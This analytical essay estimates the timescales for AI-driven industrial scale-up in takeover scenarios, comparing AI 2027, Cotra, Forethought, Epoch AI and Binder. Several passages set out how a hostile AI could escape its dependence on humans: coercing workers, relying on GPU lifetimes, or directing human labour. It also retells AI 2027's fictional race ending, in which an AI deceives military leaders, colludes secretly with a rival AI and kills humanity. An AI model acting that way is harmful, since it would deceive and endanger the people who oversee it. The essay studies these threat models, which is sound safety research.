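# Timescales for industrial scale-up in fast and slow AI takeover scenarios

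## What the scenarios are timing and how industrial growth is measured

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain control of the world at humanity's expense. Takeover scenarios usually begin with AI systems helping to design better AI systems until superintelligence arrives, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every kind of cognitive work. Software cannot mine copper or generate electricity, so in these scenarios AI systems then direct the construction of robots, factories, chip plants and power stations. Forecasters' estimates of how long this construction would take range from about a year to several decades.

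In a fast scenario, AI-run industry reaches or passes the scale of human industry within a few years of superintelligence, because robots and automated factories build more robots and factories at an accelerating rate (an "industrial explosion"). In a slow scenario, the same growth takes a decade or more because building times, supply chains, regulation or the late automation of manual work delay it.

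### Why the speed matters for a takeover

Present-day AI needs human labour to keep running, as the research group AI Impacts explained in a blog post on whether an AI system could kill everyone and survive. People run the power stations that supply the data centres, and others make the spare parts. The graphics processing units (GPUs) that run AI models last about five to seven years. Replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, which depends on a few key firms at each step and a great deal of engineers' unwritten know-how. An AI system that wiped out humanity today would therefore lose its power supply. People who suspected an AI system of hostile aims could also cut it off by closing the data centre or stopping deliveries of chips.

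The post considers some ways around this problem. An AI system might work out how to do all these jobs, but it could not be sure of its skills without practising them, and people would notice it making semiconductors or running its own grid far more easily than they would notice it lying. It might instead persuade or coerce the workers, but they are numerous and live all over the world. One reader objected that the author had never tried to solve the problem from the AI's side and had therefore missed obvious partial solutions. The lifetime of the chips seems to be one. If an AI system could keep the electricity on, its existing GPUs would give it some years to build a replacement supply chain, which is enough time for a two-year build-up but not a fifteen-year one.

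In AI 2027, a scenario by a team of forecasters, a superintelligent system could perhaps stage a coup in December 2027. But humans could probably still "pull the plug", so it works through ordinary politics while a robot economy grows. Scott Alexander, one of the team, wrote in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the faster a hostile AI automates the economy, the sooner it can kill all humans "without the lights going out". *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, argues more generally that many routes to takeover depend on new physical infrastructure under AI control, so faster industrial growth, other things equal, brings forward the date at which AI could overthrow humanity.

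Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, proposed a term for the end of this dependence in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. She defined a "self-sufficient AI population" as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Robots would have to repair the grid and the data centres to keep the existing AI systems running. To expand, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. The test is based on what machines actually do, so a population would fail if AI systems could run every power station but people still ran them all. Cotra considers this a merit of the definition because forecasters then have to say how quickly companies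 would deploy what they have.

AI systems would need to be self-sufficient to kill everyone, but they may not need to be to take control. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and hold it while manipulated or coerced people still did key physical work. Slow industrial growth therefore protects better against extinction than against loss of control.

Weaker milestones matter for the same reason. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guessed that the current AI population needs the work of tens of millions of people. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, coerced people or willing defectors might be enough to keep a hostile AI system supplied.

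Cotra later divided the road to full automation into stages, again in Planned Obsolescence. She measures each by what would happen to a sector's output if its human workers vanished:

- At *adequacy*, machines left alone produce something, however little. In every major sector today they would produce nothing.
- At *parity*, removing the AI systems would do more damage to output than removing the people.
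- At *supremacy*, output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner only holds a computer back.

She applies the scale to AI production, meaning chips, chip plants, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI. Bare self-sufficiency is close to adequacy on this scale. A fast scenario needs far more, since an AI population that can only just sustain itself might still be tiny compared with human industry.

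### Rates, stocks and doublings

The term "robot numbers" often refers to either the annual rate of production or the stock. The annual rate is current output expressed as units per year. The stock is the number of robots in existence, which is all those made so far minus those scrapped.

Annual installations of industrial robots can fall while the total stock keeps growing. Factories worldwide installed 542,000 robots in 2024, 2% fewer than in the record year of 2022, but the stock grew by 9% in 2024 to 4,664,000, according to the *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025) from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). In 2025 installations rose 11% to more than 600,000, and the stock rose another 9% to 5 million, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The stock grew by well under 600,000, so roughly 200,000 older robots must have dropped out of the count.

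An annual rate can also be based on a single month's output. AI 2027 has its robot economy making a million robots a month by the end of 2028, an annual rate of 12 million. The number actually made in 2028 could be much lower. If monthly output doubled every two months during the year, the total would be about 3.4 million.

The doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double. For steady growth it is

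$$\text{doubling time} = \frac{\ln 2}{r}$$

where $\ln 2$ is about 0.693 and $r$ is the continuous growth rate. For a figure quoted as a yearly percentage $g$, the exact value is $r = \ln(1+g)$. The difference is trivial for small percentages and large for big ones: output that grows 100% a year doubles in one year, and putting 1.00 into the formula in place of 0.693 would give about eight months. At 9% a year the stock of industrial robots doubles in 8.0 years. Installations growing at 11% double in 6.6. Forethought, writing in 2025, put the most recent doubling of the world's robots at six years, so the stock is now growing a little more slowly than its recent average.

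A second formula gives the number of doublings between two levels:

$$\text{number of doublings} = \log_2\left(\frac{\text{final}}{\text{initial}}\right)$$

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, by Denain and Rivière (2026) of the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that roughly 16,000 humanoid robots were produced in 2025. Some forecasters talk of a billion a year. Reaching that level would require a 62,500-fold increase, or almost exactly 16 doublings. This would take 16 years if annual production doubled every year, or eight if it doubled every six months. Reaching it in five years would require a doubling time of a little under four months, and reaching it in one year would require a doubling time of 23 days.

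Forecasters who expect a quick climb do not usually assume a 23-day doubling time starting from today's robot makers. Output may already have grown a good deal by the time superintelligence arrives, leaving fewer doublings to do. These forecasters also rely on conversion, which means refitting existing factories to make a different product. A converted car plant already has a building, workforce and power supply, so it can start making robots at a scale that a start-up would need many doublings to reach.

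### Where the clock starts

Forecasts that seem to contradict each other sometimes count from different events. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters behind AI 2027, guessed in a comment under *How quickly could robots scale up* that the world would reach a billion humanoid robots a year within about a year of superintelligence. Benjamin Todd, in *Once robots can do physical jobs*, estimated that converted car factories might reach the same rate less than five years after robots can do the work. Lee allows ten to twenty years from the first working prototype to a total of 100 million or a billion reliable robots, whereas Kokotajlo and Todd forecast yearly output. Cotra counts from January 2026, and thinks self-sufficient AI is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Her ten years have to include the remaining progress in AI as well as the time to build the factories.

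So a person can expect AI to arrive late but industry to scale up quickly afterward. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2045 and a robot economy in 2047 holds a fast view in the sense used here, even though Cotra's date is earlier.

### Lead time

The two formulas assume that growth is smooth, but it may not be, mainly because of lead time, which is the wait between deciding to build a plant and getting its first useful output.

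Suppose a certain kind of plant takes two years to build, and the world's existing plants make 1,000 machines a month. On the first day, investors with unlimited money order new plants with nine times the existing capacity. In this example, spending more money adds plants but doesn't get them built sooner. Output stays at 1,000 a month for 24 months, then jumps to 10,000 in month 25.

A smooth curve fitted only to the two end points gives a doubling time of seven and a half months, because a tenfold rise in 25 months is 3.3 doublings.

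| Month | Real monthly output | Smooth curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 12 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 24 | 1,000 | 9,100 |
| 25 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The curve matches actual output at both ends but almost nowhere in between. Over the 25 months it implies a total of about 102,000 machines, but the plants make only 34,000. An observer in month 23 would see no growth and might conclude that the boom had failed, while one who measured only the jump would calculate a doubling time of nine days. Neither growth rate helps predict later output, which depends on when the investors placed their second order. If they waited for the first plants to open, output stays flat for another two years, while the smooth curve climbs past 80,000 machines a month.

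Output in real industries grows more smoothly than this, because firms start plants at different times, lead times vary, and existing factories can add shifts while new ones are being built. A doubling time may describe growth over twenty years quite well, but it may not work over two years, which is only about as long as a single lead time. The fastest scenarios cover periods of that length.

Denain and Rivière estimate that the lead time for a new robot factory is six to nine months in China when money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. In their worked example, demand surges at the end of 2027 and builders spend much of 2028 adding capacity, so three calendar years yield only about two years of full-speed humanoid production.

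### Three separate questions

A forecast of industrial scale-up bundles together answers to three questions, and evidence on one of them may say little about the others.

Alexander distinguishes obstacles to AI progress, such as a shortage of computing power, from obstacles to automation, such as factory building times and regulation. If both kinds are significant, AI improves and automates the economy, including chip plants, in small steps over decades, and industrial scale-up has no clear starting point. The AI 2027 team expect better algorithms to carry AI past the first kind of obstacle in about a year. Superintelligence then arrives in an otherwise unchanged world, and scale-up starts with almost nothing automated. Cotra expects the capabilities needed for self-sufficiency to take several more years, by which time earlier AI systems would already have automated much of the AI supply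 chain. An earlier start may therefore leave more to automate afterwards, so a forecaster who changes the starting date must also revise the rest of the timetable.

*How fast does output grow after that?* Wartime production, recent factory projects and estimates of how quickly a fully automated economy could reproduce itself are relevant to this question. They do not help to estimate when the first robot able to do most manual work will arrive.

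If each robot needs $a_i$ units of part $i$ and the world makes $S_i$ of that part a year, then yearly robot output cannot exceed the smallest ratio $S_i/a_i$. Denain and Rivière use this method to set ceilings on robot production. These ceilings rise as suppliers expand, so the lead time of the scarcest part matters as much as its present supply. The AI 2027 team put the doubling time of their robot economy at about a year if it had to make everything itself, and at less than that because it can buy from the human economy. Once the robot economy is as large as the human one, it can no longer rely on buying from it and has to find its own raw materials and energy.

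## AI 2027: a million robots a month by the end of 2028

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a fast scenario that gives a date for almost every step. About a million people visited its web page in the first few weeks, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, through 2027 and then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues at full speed with AI systems that it does not really control, and almost everyone dies in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, it stops to rebuild its AI in a form that its staff can understand. Both endings include a rapid industrial build-up in 2028 and the figure of a million robots a month.

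### The build-up in the race ending

By December 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-5, an AI system that becomes superintelligent. Its copies think at about 200 times human speed, so by the middle of 2028 they have had the equivalent of a century to work together. Agent-5 then persuades American military leaders that China is using its AI to develop new drones, missiles and interceptors, and in Beijing, DeepCent's AI makes the same argument about the United States. The two systems have secretly agreed to support each other against the humans.

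Both governments respond by creating special economic zones for new factories and laboratories, where they waive the usual red tape and AI acts as central planner. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move in for the high pay and a share of the profits.

Humans therefore do the first round of building. Agent-5 directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, down to the details of how to build a factory. The zones don't need capable robots until people have built the plants to make them, which answers the common objection to fast scenarios that robots are still too clumsy for construction work. They first need a very large number of willing workers and enough machinery for those workers to install. Forethought treats AI-directed human labour as a separate stage and argues that it could raise physical output tenfold within a few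 years. Robot output in the race ending grows by far more than that in one year. The two claims are compatible because output of a single product can grow much faster than total output if workers and factories switch to it from other products.

Some of the new capacity goes to consumer goods and some to weapons, but most goes to building more capacity. AI 2027 says "they" are producing a million new robots a month by the end of 2028, but doesn't specify whether "they" means the United States, China or both. The sentence follows a description of zones in both countries, so a combined total seems the natural reading. If each country made a million a month, the world would be making 24 million robots a year instead of 12 million.

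By late 2029 the zones are overcrowded with robots and factories, and investors open more of them around the world. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the old and new zones and large parts of the ocean. For about three months it expands around the places where people live, covering prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 the AI finds the remaining humans too much of an obstacle and kills them with biological weapons.

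AI 2027's doubling time of about a year makes it hard to explain how production of a million robots a month leads to crowded oceans. If robot production doubled every year from the end of 2028, the zones would make about 22 million more robots by early 2030, or one for every 370 people on Earth. If it doubled every two months, they would make about 370 million. The story after 2028 therefore seems to require either a doubling time well under a year or factories and solar panels that take up far more room than the number of robots suggests. Trade with the human economy would help, but less and less as the robot economy grew.

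### Buying the car factories

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's AI is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task by February 2028, though not yet superintelligent, and it designs new robots very quickly. The bottleneck is the physical work of buying and assembling equipment, making the machines and moving them. The United States builds about a million cars a month, and AI 2027 suggests that a buyer who converted 10% of the car factories might make 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by then, so a fraction of a percent of its shares would pay for the factories (half a percent is $50 billion). Production is then on course to reach a million units a month by mid-2028, about six months earlier than in the race ending.

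The 100,000 figure assumes a factory can make one robot in place of one car. At that ratio, making a million robots a month would take every car factory in the United States, and OpenBrain would have four or five months to convert them. Todd's estimate of a billion robots a year from the world's car factories implies more than ten robots per car, since the world makes fewer than 100 million cars a year. At ten robots per car, converting the first tenth of the American factories would be enough. A humanoid robot is far lighter than a car, which favours the higher ratio, but it has many motors and joints for its weight, which favours the lower one.

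Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that this would be the fastest conversion of assembly lines in history. They think it plausible because almost a million superintelligences would soon be running it. The superintelligences could tell workers by video call which piece to install where, while tracking every delivery from every supplier. As a precedent, they cite a remark by Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about 10% of the normal time. They take the remark "with a massive grain of salt" and say that they would otherwise forecast much faster growth. Even at face value, the example shows only how quickly a determined buyer can install equipment. Musk's suppliers already had factories that made the chips, whereas OpenBrain would have to find machinery for a product that nobody yet makes in such numbers.

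### The argument about doubling times

An appendix on robot economy doubling times, included with both endings, gives the reasoning behind these figures. Its starting point is the Second World War, when the United States and many other countries switched car factories to making planes and tanks, and redirected raw materials and transport to match. AI 2027 imagines a similar conversion at about five times the speed. It calls this a reasonable guess that allows for bottlenecks, but describes it as very uncertain and gives no calculation. The conversion takes four or five months in the slowdown ending, so the guess implies that human managers could switch most of a national car industry to making robots in about two years.

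The war is good evidence that existing factories can change product in an emergency. It is weaker evidence that they could do so five times faster, because that depends on how much of the conversion time is spent on planning and mistakes and how much on waiting for machinery. The steps that better management cannot speed up would have to take no more than a fifth of the original schedule. Conversion also changes what factories make while adding little to total industrial capacity, so AI 2027 needs a separate argument for growth after the conversions end.

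For that they turn to weight. A modern car factory, they argue, produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year, so a fully robotic economy under superintelligent management might reproduce itself in less than a year too. Their example is Tesla's Gigafactory Shanghai, which has 4.5 million square feet of floor and makes 750,000 vehicles a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons of cars. They have no figure for the weight of the factory, so they use the Empire State Building as a guide, with 365,000 tons for 2.77 million square feet:

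$$\frac{365{,}000}{2.77\text{ million}} \times 4.5\text{ million} \approx 593{,}000 \text{ tons}$$

At 1.5 million tons a year, the factory would produce its own weight in 4.7 months. It is probably lighter than estimated, because a low building needs less structure per square foot than a skyscraper. Even if the floor were two and a half times as large, the factory would take only about a year to produce its own weight.

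But a car factory does not produce the equipment needed to build another one. Other firms made the presses, paint shops, robot arms and steel frames in the Shanghai plant, using machines that came from still other firms. Most of the weight of the plant's cars also comes from outside, as steel, glass, batteries and parts. The relevant comparison is therefore between the output and the weight of the whole industrial chain, including the mines, steelworks, chip plants and power stations. The appendix does not estimate this. Tons are a poor unit for it anyway, because a ton of chip-making equipment takes far more work to make than a ton of car body.

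The weight argument also ignores lead time. Suppose a set of factories can make its own weight in $T$ years, uses all its output to build more factories, and waits $L$ years before each new factory opens. The capacity that opens today depends on output $L$ years ago, when the whole system was smaller. Steady growth at the continuous rate $r$ then has to satisfy

$$r = \frac{1}{T}\,e^{-rL}$$

With no lead time, $r$ is $1/T$ and the doubling time is 0.693 times $T$. The table gives the doubling time for the Shanghai figure of 4.7 months and for a supply chain that weighs ten times as much as the car factory. The factor of ten is only an illustration.

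| Lead time for new factories | Chain weighs the same as the car factory | Chain weighs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 months | 2.7 years |
| One year | 8.6 months | 3.4 years |
| Two years | 12.5 months | 3.9 years |

AI 2027's doubling time of about a year fits the top half of this range, or a light chain with slow building. It doesn't fit a heavy chain unless superintelligent engineers also make the factories much more productive, and AI 2027 does expect newer factories to be better. Part of the zones' output goes to weapons and consumer goods, which would slow their growth relative to the table.

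The appendix then suggests that a doubling time of a year could dramatically underestimate the speed of growth. Plants and insects can double their numbers in weeks, and bacteria in hours. AI 2027 imagines a new kind of indigestible algae that doubles twice a day and covers the whole ocean in two months, with engineered predators that turn the algae into useful products. The two-month figure is arithmetically possible, since a single cell a hundredth of a millimetre wide needs about 82 doublings to cover the ocean's surface, which would take 41 days. Real algae can also grow very fast, but they have not covered the ocean because they run out of nutrients and other creatures eat them. Making the algae indigestible removes the second limit, and the appendix says that the shorter doubling times assume raw materials are available.

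Living things prove that the laws of physics allow self-copying machinery with a doubling time far below a year, but they are little evidence of what robot factories could do in 2028. A bacterium builds itself from simple molecules with equipment that no engineer can yet design from scratch, while the robots in the scenario are built with steel tools in converted car plants. AI 2027 seems to recognize this difference, since it says the robot economy could "eventually" double in weeks or hours and doesn't use those rates for the first years.

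The appendix also draws on economic history. The world economy now doubles about every twenty years, and countries such as China have sometimes doubled theirs in under ten. Growth rates have risen by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) over human history, so AI 2027 considers it plausible that superintelligence would raise them by several more. In its scenario, growth speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or 32 times, over a few years, which cuts the doubling time from twenty years to 7.6 months. The historical record makes a large acceleration less surprising, but the earlier accelerations took centuries or longer, and nothing in the record shows that one could happen in two or three years.

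Kokotajlo and colleagues don't expect a shortage of raw materials. The robot economy would depend on human mines at first, but by the time it outgrew them, the superintelligences would have found new deposits and invented ways to exploit them, such as robots that strip-mine the seabed. This forecast is based on expected inventions rather than an estimate of how fast mines can be opened.

### Sixty-fold growth in a year

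Denain and Rivière project about 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027, without any help from superintelligence. If the authors of the scenario meant humanoids, production would have to grow by a factor of 60 during 2028 to reach 12 million a year:

$$\log_2\left(\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{200{,}000}\right) = \log_2 60 \approx 5.9 \text{ doublings}$$

Over twelve months, each doubling would take about two months. The window may be shorter, because the race ending describes the creation of the zones only after its narrative has reached mid-2028. If all the growth happens in the last six months of the year, production has to double every month. The length of the window matters more than errors in the 2027 projection. Halving the number of humanoids in 2027 would add just one doubling, as would having each country make a million a month instead of a million in total.

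Denain and Rivière estimate that humanoid production has recently doubled about every six months. At that pace after 2027, it would reach 12 million a year around the end of 2030, with ordinary managers and no special zones. Young industries often slow down as they grow, so the pace may well not last another three years. But on this trend, superintelligence brings production of a million a month forward by about two years, a smaller effect than the 60-fold figure suggests. Kokotajlo's own guess of a billion humanoids a year is more than 80 times the rate in the scenario.

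Robot production can double every month or two in an economy that doubles in about a year because existing car plants are converted to make robots. Each conversion raises robot output but hardly changes total industrial capacity. This can continue only while suitable plants remain. At one robot per car, the American car industry would have none left to convert at almost exactly a million robots a month. After that, production can grow only as fast as the zones build new factories and find parts for them. A curve fitted to 2028 would therefore predict 2029 poorly, even if the scenario is right about both years.

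All of this depends on what counts as a robot. The race ending doesn't define the word. In the slowdown ending, the million a month is the total for "various kinds of new robots", including general-purpose humanoids, autonomous vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment. On a broad enough definition, the world passed that figure some time ago, according to Denain and Rivière's 2025 estimates for drones and wheeled robots.

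| What counts as a robot | Output per year | Growth needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids (projection for end of 2027) | 200,000 | 60-fold |
| Industrial robots (installed in 2025) | over 600,000 | just under 20-fold |
| Drones (2025) | 16 million | none |
| Wheeled robots, including vacuum cleaners (2025) | 33 million | none |

AI 2027 obviously doesn't mean vacuum cleaners, but autonomous vehicles are a harder case because they are on its own list. The American car industry already makes about a million vehicles a month, so it could come close to the target by fitting its usual cars with sensors and self-driving software, without converting any production lines to other products. These cars could carry freight for an AI-run economy, but they could not wire a factory or repair a power station. A million capable humanoids a month would give the zones 12 million extra pairs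 of hands within a year. The number of robots alone doesn't distinguish between these two outcomes, although the second is far closer to an industrial explosion.

### What the authors have changed since

AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, in 2026. Four of the five people who wrote the first scenario are named as authors, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum. *AI 2040* presents its scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

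This moves the starting point by two to three years, from around the end of 2027 to 2030. The date for reaching a million robots a month need not move by the same amount. If humanoid production doubled every six months until the end of 2029, it would be at 3.2 million a year when 2030 began. Another year of growth at the same pace would take it to 12.8 million, slightly over a million a month. A later superintelligence would start with a bigger robot industry, and the 60-fold rise in a year, which looks like the most extreme part of the original forecast, would shrink to about fourfold.

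The team seems to have changed its mind very little about the speed of building. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes the relevant passages. The governments confine AI-enabled industry to special economic zones, this time to monitor it, and limit the growth of robot and computing production to "only" fourfold a year, a doubling every six months. At that rate, production would take about three years to rise from 200,000 robots a year to 12 million, instead of the single year it takes in the race ending. But this is a legal ceiling, and companies in the story want to go faster. By 2032 the United States has a cap of 80 million robots, and firms pay around $200,000 for a permit to make one more. The team must therefore think that robot production would more than quadruple each year if governments left it alone.

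In the new scenario, American output grows by a little over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039, doubling every 14 months. World output rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling every 16 months on average. Both rates are slightly slower than the yearly doubling in the first scenario, and the new scenario attributes the difference to the limits on AI and robots.

The new figures are bolder in one way, because the team now expects factories to multiply almost as fast with weaker AI in charge. The first scenario justified its fivefold speed-up of the build-up by the talents of a million superintelligent managers. In the second, growth passes 80% a year in 2033, about two years before AI can match top human experts at almost all tasks. Kokotajlo describes similar growth in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a 2026 interview, with GDP rising by about 85% a year by 2032–33.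 However, the second scenario allows several more years for robots to spread first and assumes a great deal of cooperation between governments. The team gives this plan, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance.

The LessWrong reviewer endorses most of the plan but thinks the growth figures are high, and guesses that growth would be 30 to 60% a year under the weaker restrictions the reviewer expects. At those rates, output would double every 1.5 to 2.6 years. The reviewer also predicts that governments would have important disputes over how to define "robot", since the definition would determine how many machines each country could build.

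## Estimates that a fully automated economy would double in about a year

AI 2027 bases its one-year doubling time on the weight of a single car factory, which leaves out most of the supply chain. Two later estimates use national accounts and give a similar figure. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar made the first for Forethought in May 2025. For the second, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving calculated how fast the American economy could reproduce its own factories if machines did all the work.

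Both estimates assume full automation, meaning that machines do all the cognitive and physical work needed to run and expand industry. The period they estimate therefore starts later than AI 2027's, which starts at superintelligence.

### From the value of factories to a doubling time

Forethought divides the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers. In the second, robots replace the workers, and automated factories build more automated factories. In the third, very small machines (nanotechnology) take over production, because small things, such as bacteria, can copy themselves faster than large ones.

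Forethought expects the first stage to bring a one-time, tenfold rise in output, an estimate it gets by multiplying three rough numbers. AI instructions would bring the average worker close to the best, which about doubles output. Better management would bring ordinary firms closer to the top ones, which are about three times as productive as the mean. Office workers displaced by AI would take up manual work, doubling the manual workforce. The product is 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to "about 10X".

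Forethought's management factor, a 200% gain, looks too high. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder cites official American data showing that a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry makes roughly 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. He thinks AI could close about a third of such gaps, a gain of 15 to 20%, because the rest reflects factors such as location, pricing and measurement error. The extra workers would also need machines. Binder's figures imply that running every American plant every hour of the week would only about double output, so a tenfold rise would require much more equipment.

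For the second stage, Forethought estimates the doubling time in two ways. One compares what factories produce in a year with what they are worth. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. (Forethought prints both figures as billions, which can't be right. Binder, using the same bureau's tables, counts about $27 trillion of private buildings and equipment in the whole country.) If all that value took the form of new factories and machines, manufacturing would replace itself in

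$$\frac{5.4}{2.6} \approx 2.1 \text{ years}$$

This assumes that the new machines stand idle until the whole stock has doubled. If they start producing at once, growth compounds at 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 a year, and the doubling time falls to 1.4 years. Some of the output would have to replace worn-out equipment, which would make the doubling time longer.

Davidson and Hadshar start from a doubling time of two years and adjust it. They consider the time needed to build factories a small correction. Human labour makes up very roughly half the cost of new capital, but they expect robots to more than offset this by costing less and working through the night. They then guess that AI managers would raise productivity enough to cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which brings it down to a year or less.

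The calculation covers only manufacturing. Unlike AI 2027's car factory argument, it includes the firms that make factory equipment, but it leaves out mines, power stations and railways, which would also have to double.

The other method starts from the value of a robot's work. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that matched the best human workers and ran day and night could do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that cost is based on renting space in an existing factory. If the number of robots doubled every year, new factories would have to pay for themselves in about a year instead of the usual ten, which would multiply the factory part of the cost by ten. Builders would also have to finish each factory in weeks to keep up with a five-month doubling time. Forethought finds that both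 problems fade when the doubling time is around two years, so it lengthens its estimate to between one and two years. It then halves that estimate, assuming that half of a robot's cost is human mental work that AI would do for almost nothing.

Wages are a poor guide to doubling times because they reflect what a worker is worth while workers are scarce. In an economy with millions of spare robots and too few machine tools, one more robot would earn very little. Binder's robots are cheaper than Forethought's and repay their cost in six weeks, yet the economy he models still takes about a year to double because it has to copy the steelworks and construction equipment as well. Davidson and Hadshar also put less weight on the wage-based method. They call their piece a rough research note, and they give the doubling time as "on the order of a year" in the main text but "a few years" at the end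 of the appendix.

### Why the doublings would not keep getting faster

Forethought expects the doubling time to shrink as industry grows. Products usually get cheaper as producers gain experience, and Davidson and Hadshar assume that robots would double in number twice as fast if they became twice as easy to make. In most of the industries for which they found data, costs halved after one to ten doublings of production. The figure is three doublings for the economy as a whole and may be one for robots, though the robot figure comes from ARK Invest, an investment firm that doesn't provide its raw data. Davidson and Hadshar settle on a range of one to five doublings.

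Suppose it takes three doublings, and that the first ones take a year each. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and so on:

$$3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + \dots = \frac{3}{1 - \frac{1}{2}} = 6 \text{ years}$$

Taken literally, the estimate implies that industry would become infinitely large six years after full automation. This would take two years if growth sped up after every doubling, and ten years if it sped up after every five doublings.

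Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought suggests that machines complex enough to rebuild an economy could double in days or weeks at the fastest. It also estimates that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots. Neither limit changes the timetable much. In the series above, the doubling time falls to six days after 18 doublings, when 5.9 of the six years have already passed.

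The weak point is that these figures for past industries measure cost, and a cheaper factory doesn't necessarily open any sooner. Concrete has to set and furnace linings have to cure. A new chip plant also needs time to get its share of faulty chips down. Binder treats steps like these as physical minimums that AI could not remove. The lead-time equation used earlier for AI 2027's factories, $r = \frac{1}{T}e^{-rL}$, gives an idea of their effect. Here is the same series with a wait of half a year before each new factory opens:

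| Doublings | Time per doubling, no wait | Time per doubling, half-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 12 months | 15.6 months |
| 4–6 | 6 months | 9.4 months |
| 7–9 | 3 months | 6.0 months |
| 10–12 | 6.5 weeks | 4.1 months |
| 13–15 | 3 weeks | 3.0 months |
| 16–18 | 11 days | 2.3 months |
| **Total** | **5.9 years** | **10.1 years** |

When the wait for factories to be built is included, each halving of cost shortens the doubling time by a smaller fraction than the last, and the series no longer adds up to a finite number of years. Binder derives the same result. Once the wait is about as long as the doubling time, growth depends only on the logarithm of the factories' productivity, so doubling that productivity barely speeds up growth. Forethought's series would hold only if building times halved every time costs did.

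Eighteen doublings in ten years would still mean growth of more than 260,000-fold. The first few rows matter most for a takeover, and in those rows the wait adds three or four months to each doubling.

### Binder's input-output model

Binder's calculation includes the mines, power stations and machine makers that the other estimates leave out. It uses an input-output table, which records what every industry buys from every other, such as how many dollars of electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and American military planners later used it to study how fast industry could mobilise for a war with the Soviet Union. Binder uses the US government's table for 2017, which covers 398 industries, and adds official figures on the buildings and machines each industry owns and how fast they wear out.

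All output then has to go somewhere:

$$x = Ax + Dx + B\frac{dx}{dt} + c$$

Here $x$ is a list of how much each industry produces in a year. $Ax$ is the part that other industries use up as materials, $Dx$ replaces worn-out equipment, and $c$ is what people consume. The matrix $B$ holds the equipment each industry needs per dollar of yearly output, so $B\,dx/dt$ is the new equipment that growth requires. To find the maximum speed, Binder sets consumption to zero and looks for a mix of industries $v$ that can all grow together at one rate $g$:

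$$(I - A - D)\,v = g\,B\,v$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Only one mix with a positive amount of every industry solves this equation, and its $g$ is the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. The name comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to compute it.

Suppose a single industry makes everything, and each dollar of its yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacement equipment, and requires plant worth 80 cents. The remaining 40 cents can buy more plant, so the economy grows at 0.40/0.80, or 0.5 a year, and doubles every 1.4 years.

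In the real table, the fastest-growing mix differs sharply from the American economy. Construction rises from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, and basic metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Robot manufacturing is only 1.4% of output, so even expensive robots do not slow growth much.

Binder starts by assuming free labour, then adds costs one at a time. In the table below, "wartime running" means that every plant works around the clock, with realistic stops for maintenance. "Non-stop running" means that no plant ever stops. He expects a robot economy to fall between the two.

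| Costs included | Growth a year, wartime running | Doubling time | Growth a year, non-stop running | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.85 | 0.8 years | 1.38 | 0.5 years |
| + robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years | 1.26 | 0.55 years |
| + dearer mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 years | 1.20 | 0.6 years |
| + delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 0.95 | 0.7 years |
| + human consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 years | 0.57 | 1.2 years |

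For the second row, Binder assumes a $30,000 robot body and a $425,000 share of a data centre that provides the computing for about 130 workers. If both robots and computing cost ten times as much, growth falls to 0.46 a year and the doubling time rises to 1.5 years. The computing figure relies on Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain. His plausible range covers four orders of magnitude, so the tenfold test covers only part of it.

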